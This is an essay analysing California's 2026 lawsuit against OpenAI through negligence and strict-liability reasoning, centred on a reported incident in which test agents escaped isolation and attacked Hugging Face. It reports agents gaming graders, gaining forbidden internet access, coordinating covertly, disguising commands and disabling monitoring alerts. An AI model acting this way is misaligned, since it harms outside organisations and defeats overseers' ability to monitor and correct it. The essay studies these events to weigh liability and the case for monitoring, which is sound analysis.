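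The most complete outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI accepted the figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

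Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the exercises. As agency theory would predict, they tried to raise their scores by fooling the grading program instead of doing the task. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. The attack was unnecessary because the agents had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they got them.

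Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models or applications.

### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, without proper oversight or the protections it builds into its public products. He also says OpenAI ignored or missed signs weeks earlier that agents were escaping. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds the allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own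 safety policy called for. According to Bonta, the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. It said the steps it has taken since July include publishing a technical report, commissioning an independent one, notifying affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

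Bonta uses both kinds of reasoning in his complaint. He describes a worst case, without giving its probability, when he writes that a future loss of control could endanger "any product or service that relies on a computer system or internet connection". He also calls the July attack foreseeable, which is a claim about how likely it was.

Bonta is suing OpenAI under California's law against unfair business practices and its law on public nuisance (interference with rights that the whole community shares), not for negligence. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, but it could count in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a court to order changes in its practices. Either could cost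 far more than the penalties. Still, negligence law has the best-known test of whether someone should have guarded against a foreseeable accident.

### The barge and the formula

In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted some mooring lines in New York Harbor, and the barge *Anna C* drifted away, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have raised the alarm in time for other boats to keep it afloat. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. He reasoned that the owner was at fault if

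*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the loss if one happens. He held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

Suppose a precaution costs OpenAI $5 million and would prevent a break-in that causes a loss of $200 million. If the chance of a break-in is 1%, the expected loss is $2 million and the company doesn't have to take the precaution. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $20 million and it does. The two sides could agree on both dollar figures and still disagree about the verdict, because it depends on whether a careful company would have put the probability above 2.5%.

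Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the calculation should use the reduction in probability. If monitoring would stop 60% of break-ins, OpenAI has a duty to monitor when the original chance of a break-in is above about 4.2%. Monitoring AI agents may be less reliable than that. METR found small false entries in roughly 7% of the ag

 transcripts it evaluated, because some agents had learned to disguise the commands they ran. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

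### One per cent or ten

Hand wrote that the danger from an unattended barge varies with place and time, and is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. So the right probability for OpenAI is the one a careful company would have estimated in early July, knowing what OpenAI knew, rather than the average over all the tests OpenAI has ever run.

METR can't determine what that was, because its inquiry didn't cover the earlier incidents in training and nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. The main public evidence is OpenAI's own technical report. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised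 that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July another alert led responders to discover that someone or something had taken control of a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began communicating the next day.

Suppose a careful company would have put the chance of a serious break-in at 1% before the warnings. By Bayes' theorem, that probability rises above 2.5% if such warnings are a little more than two and a half times as likely before a break-in as they are otherwise, and reaches 10% if they are eleven times as likely. Agents had already reached the internet without permission, which was surely stronger evidence than the 2.5% threshold requires.

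OpenAI's best answer is that it had made repairs, and the agents got out in July through a different flaw that nobody had known about. A company that believed it had closed the gap could reasonably have returned to a low estimate of the risk. That would be convincing for a hazard such as a storm, which doesn't search for a way in. But thousands of agents were searching for ways to score better, and they could find another gap after one was closed. A security engineer would have expected the risk to stay high until OpenAI had dealt with the searching as well as the flaw.

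OpenAI also reports that its incident-response leaders didn't grasp the significance of the messages at the time. This helps explain the decision but is a weaker defense of it, because courts generally treat employers as knowing what their employees learn at work. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then the attack had been over for about a week, and Hugging Face had already announced it.

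### Rare failures and shared ones

OpenAI could also argue that any one agent is unlikely to misbehave. Suppose, for illustration, that each run independently has a 0.8% chance of going wrong. Then an average of 9.6 out of 1,200 runs would misbehave, and the chance that at least one misbehaves is 1 − 0.992<sup>1,200</sup>, or about 99.99%.

So an incident rate that seems low for one run makes an incident almost certain when a company launches thousands of agents. If the runs were independent, the number of incidents would still be predictable. More than 25 would occur in fewer than one batch in 10,000, and 700 would be practically impossible.

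The July runs weren't independent. The agents shared what they found and divided up the work, and METR concluded that they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Copies of one model also tend to have the same faults, as the cars in a fleet with shared software do. An average rate hides all of this. Compare independent runs with runs that usually all behave but occasionally go wrong together, 700 at a time:

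| For batches of 1,200 runs | Independent | Failing together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number misbehaving | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Batches with no misbehaviour | 1 in 15,000 | 72 in 73 |
| Number misbehaving in a bad batch | usually 4 to 16 | 700 |

Both columns have a misbehaviour rate of 0.8%, but a company whose agents fail together could run 50 batches and still have an even chance of seeing no misbehaviour. The July attack might not have stood out in an average either. METR doesn't give the exact number of agents launched, but if it was 35,000, the 700 attackers were 2% of them.

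Cooperation also makes each agent more dangerous. Suppose a break-in requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so if 700 agents work separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.07%. If they pool their discoveries, the chance that the group makes all three is about 99.7%. In Hand's formula, then, *P* has to be the chance that the whole batch causes a break-in, and *L* the loss that the agents could cause together, rather than one agent's misbehaviour rate and the harm it could do alone.

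### The case for OpenAI

Companies run tests like these to find failures before the public does. OpenAI switched off some safeguards because a test with the filters on measures the filters as well as the model. For the same reason, it had trained gpt-oss to stop refusing biology questions. If every failure in a test led to a lawsuit, companies would have a reason to test less or make their tests easier, and dangerous abilities would be discovered after release. OpenAI also let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts, and METR admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from doing the same.

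Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose a large company receives 1,000 security alerts a year, one of which precedes a $200 million break-in. If stopping work cost $5 million per alert, stopping for every alert would cost $5 billion to prevent a $200 million loss. After the break-in, people look only at the alert that preceded it. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), some participants decided in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others judged the same decision after learning that a flood had happened, and most found the city negligent.

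Even specialists didn't expect what happened in July. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a member of the investigating team recalls assuming that the attack came from one initial agent, or that OpenAI had set the agents up to work together. But the unexpected scale of an accident is usually a weak defence, because courts tend to ask whether someone could have foreseen that general kind of harm. In May, OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

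Both sides can also use the claim that every lab has this problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony that many of these companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. So OpenAI may have been no more careless than its rivals, but incidents across the industry are also a reason to expect another. Hand rejected the defence of common practice in 1932, in a case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs then carried radios that could have warned them of it, and he held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

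California's case is strongest on monitoring. A filter that blocks a model's actions would spoil a test of its abilities, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not. OpenAI concludes in its report that the guardrails on its public products would have classified the July activity as unsafe. It therefore already had much of what it needed to build such a monitor, which suggests that *B*, the burden of the precaution, was small. OpenAI would still have had to run the monitor on an enormous number of transcripts and have people ready to respond, but if *B* was low, it had a duty to monitor even if the probability of harm was modest.

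### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that are dangerous even when done carefully. If a court applied it to OpenAI, the court wouldn't have to decide whether the right probability was 1% or 10%. OpenAI would have to estimate it in advance and pay for its own mistake if the estimate was too low. That is an advantage because the company knows far more about its models than a judge does.

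Strict liability also affects how many risky tests a company runs. Suppose a series of tests is worth $6 million to a company, and a $5 million precaution lowers the chance of a $200 million loss from 10% to 1%. Under negligence, the company takes the precaution, runs the tests and gains $1 million, while outsiders bear the remaining expected loss of $2 million. Under strict liability, the company bears that loss too, so the tests would cost it $7 million and it doesn't run them. This is the better result if only the company benefits from the tests. But if they also give the public $3 million worth of warning about what the models can do, their total value is $9 million and the company should run them. OpenAI's argument about the value of testing is therefore a stronger objection to strict liability than to negligence.

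Bonta comes close to the reasoning behind strict liability when he writes that businesses and governments shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June suit that goes further, with claims that include both negligence and strict liability.

### Losses too large to pay

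Both rules deter less when the possible loss is more than the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-10,000 risk of causing a $5 trillion loss. The expected loss to society is $500 million, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend $50 million on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though the precaution is worth ten times that to society. Neither rule could be enforced after human extinction, because no one would be left to bring a lawsuit.

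Strict liability can give a company less incentive to take precautions than negligence does in such cases. Suppose another precaution costs $6 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it lowers the company's expected payments from $10 million to $5 million, so the company saves less than it spends. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution has met its duty and owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, so it saves the full $10 million.

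Governments can require companies to carry insurance, but insurers also have limited funds, and one failure that hits thousands of customers at once could bankrupt the insurers. The kind of court order Bonta wants doesn't depend on how much a company can pay, and it can take effect before a disaster. To decide which precautions are worth ordering, the judge would still need some idea of how likely the disaster is.

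The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the part of the risk that no company could pay for. In the example, that part is a 1 in 10,000 chance of $4.9 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $490 million. If the same carelessness has a one in ten chance of causing a small accident that the company can pay for, the punitive damages for each such accident should be $4.9 billion. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 would award a tenth of that, and it would have no record of past catastrophes to show which estimate was closer.
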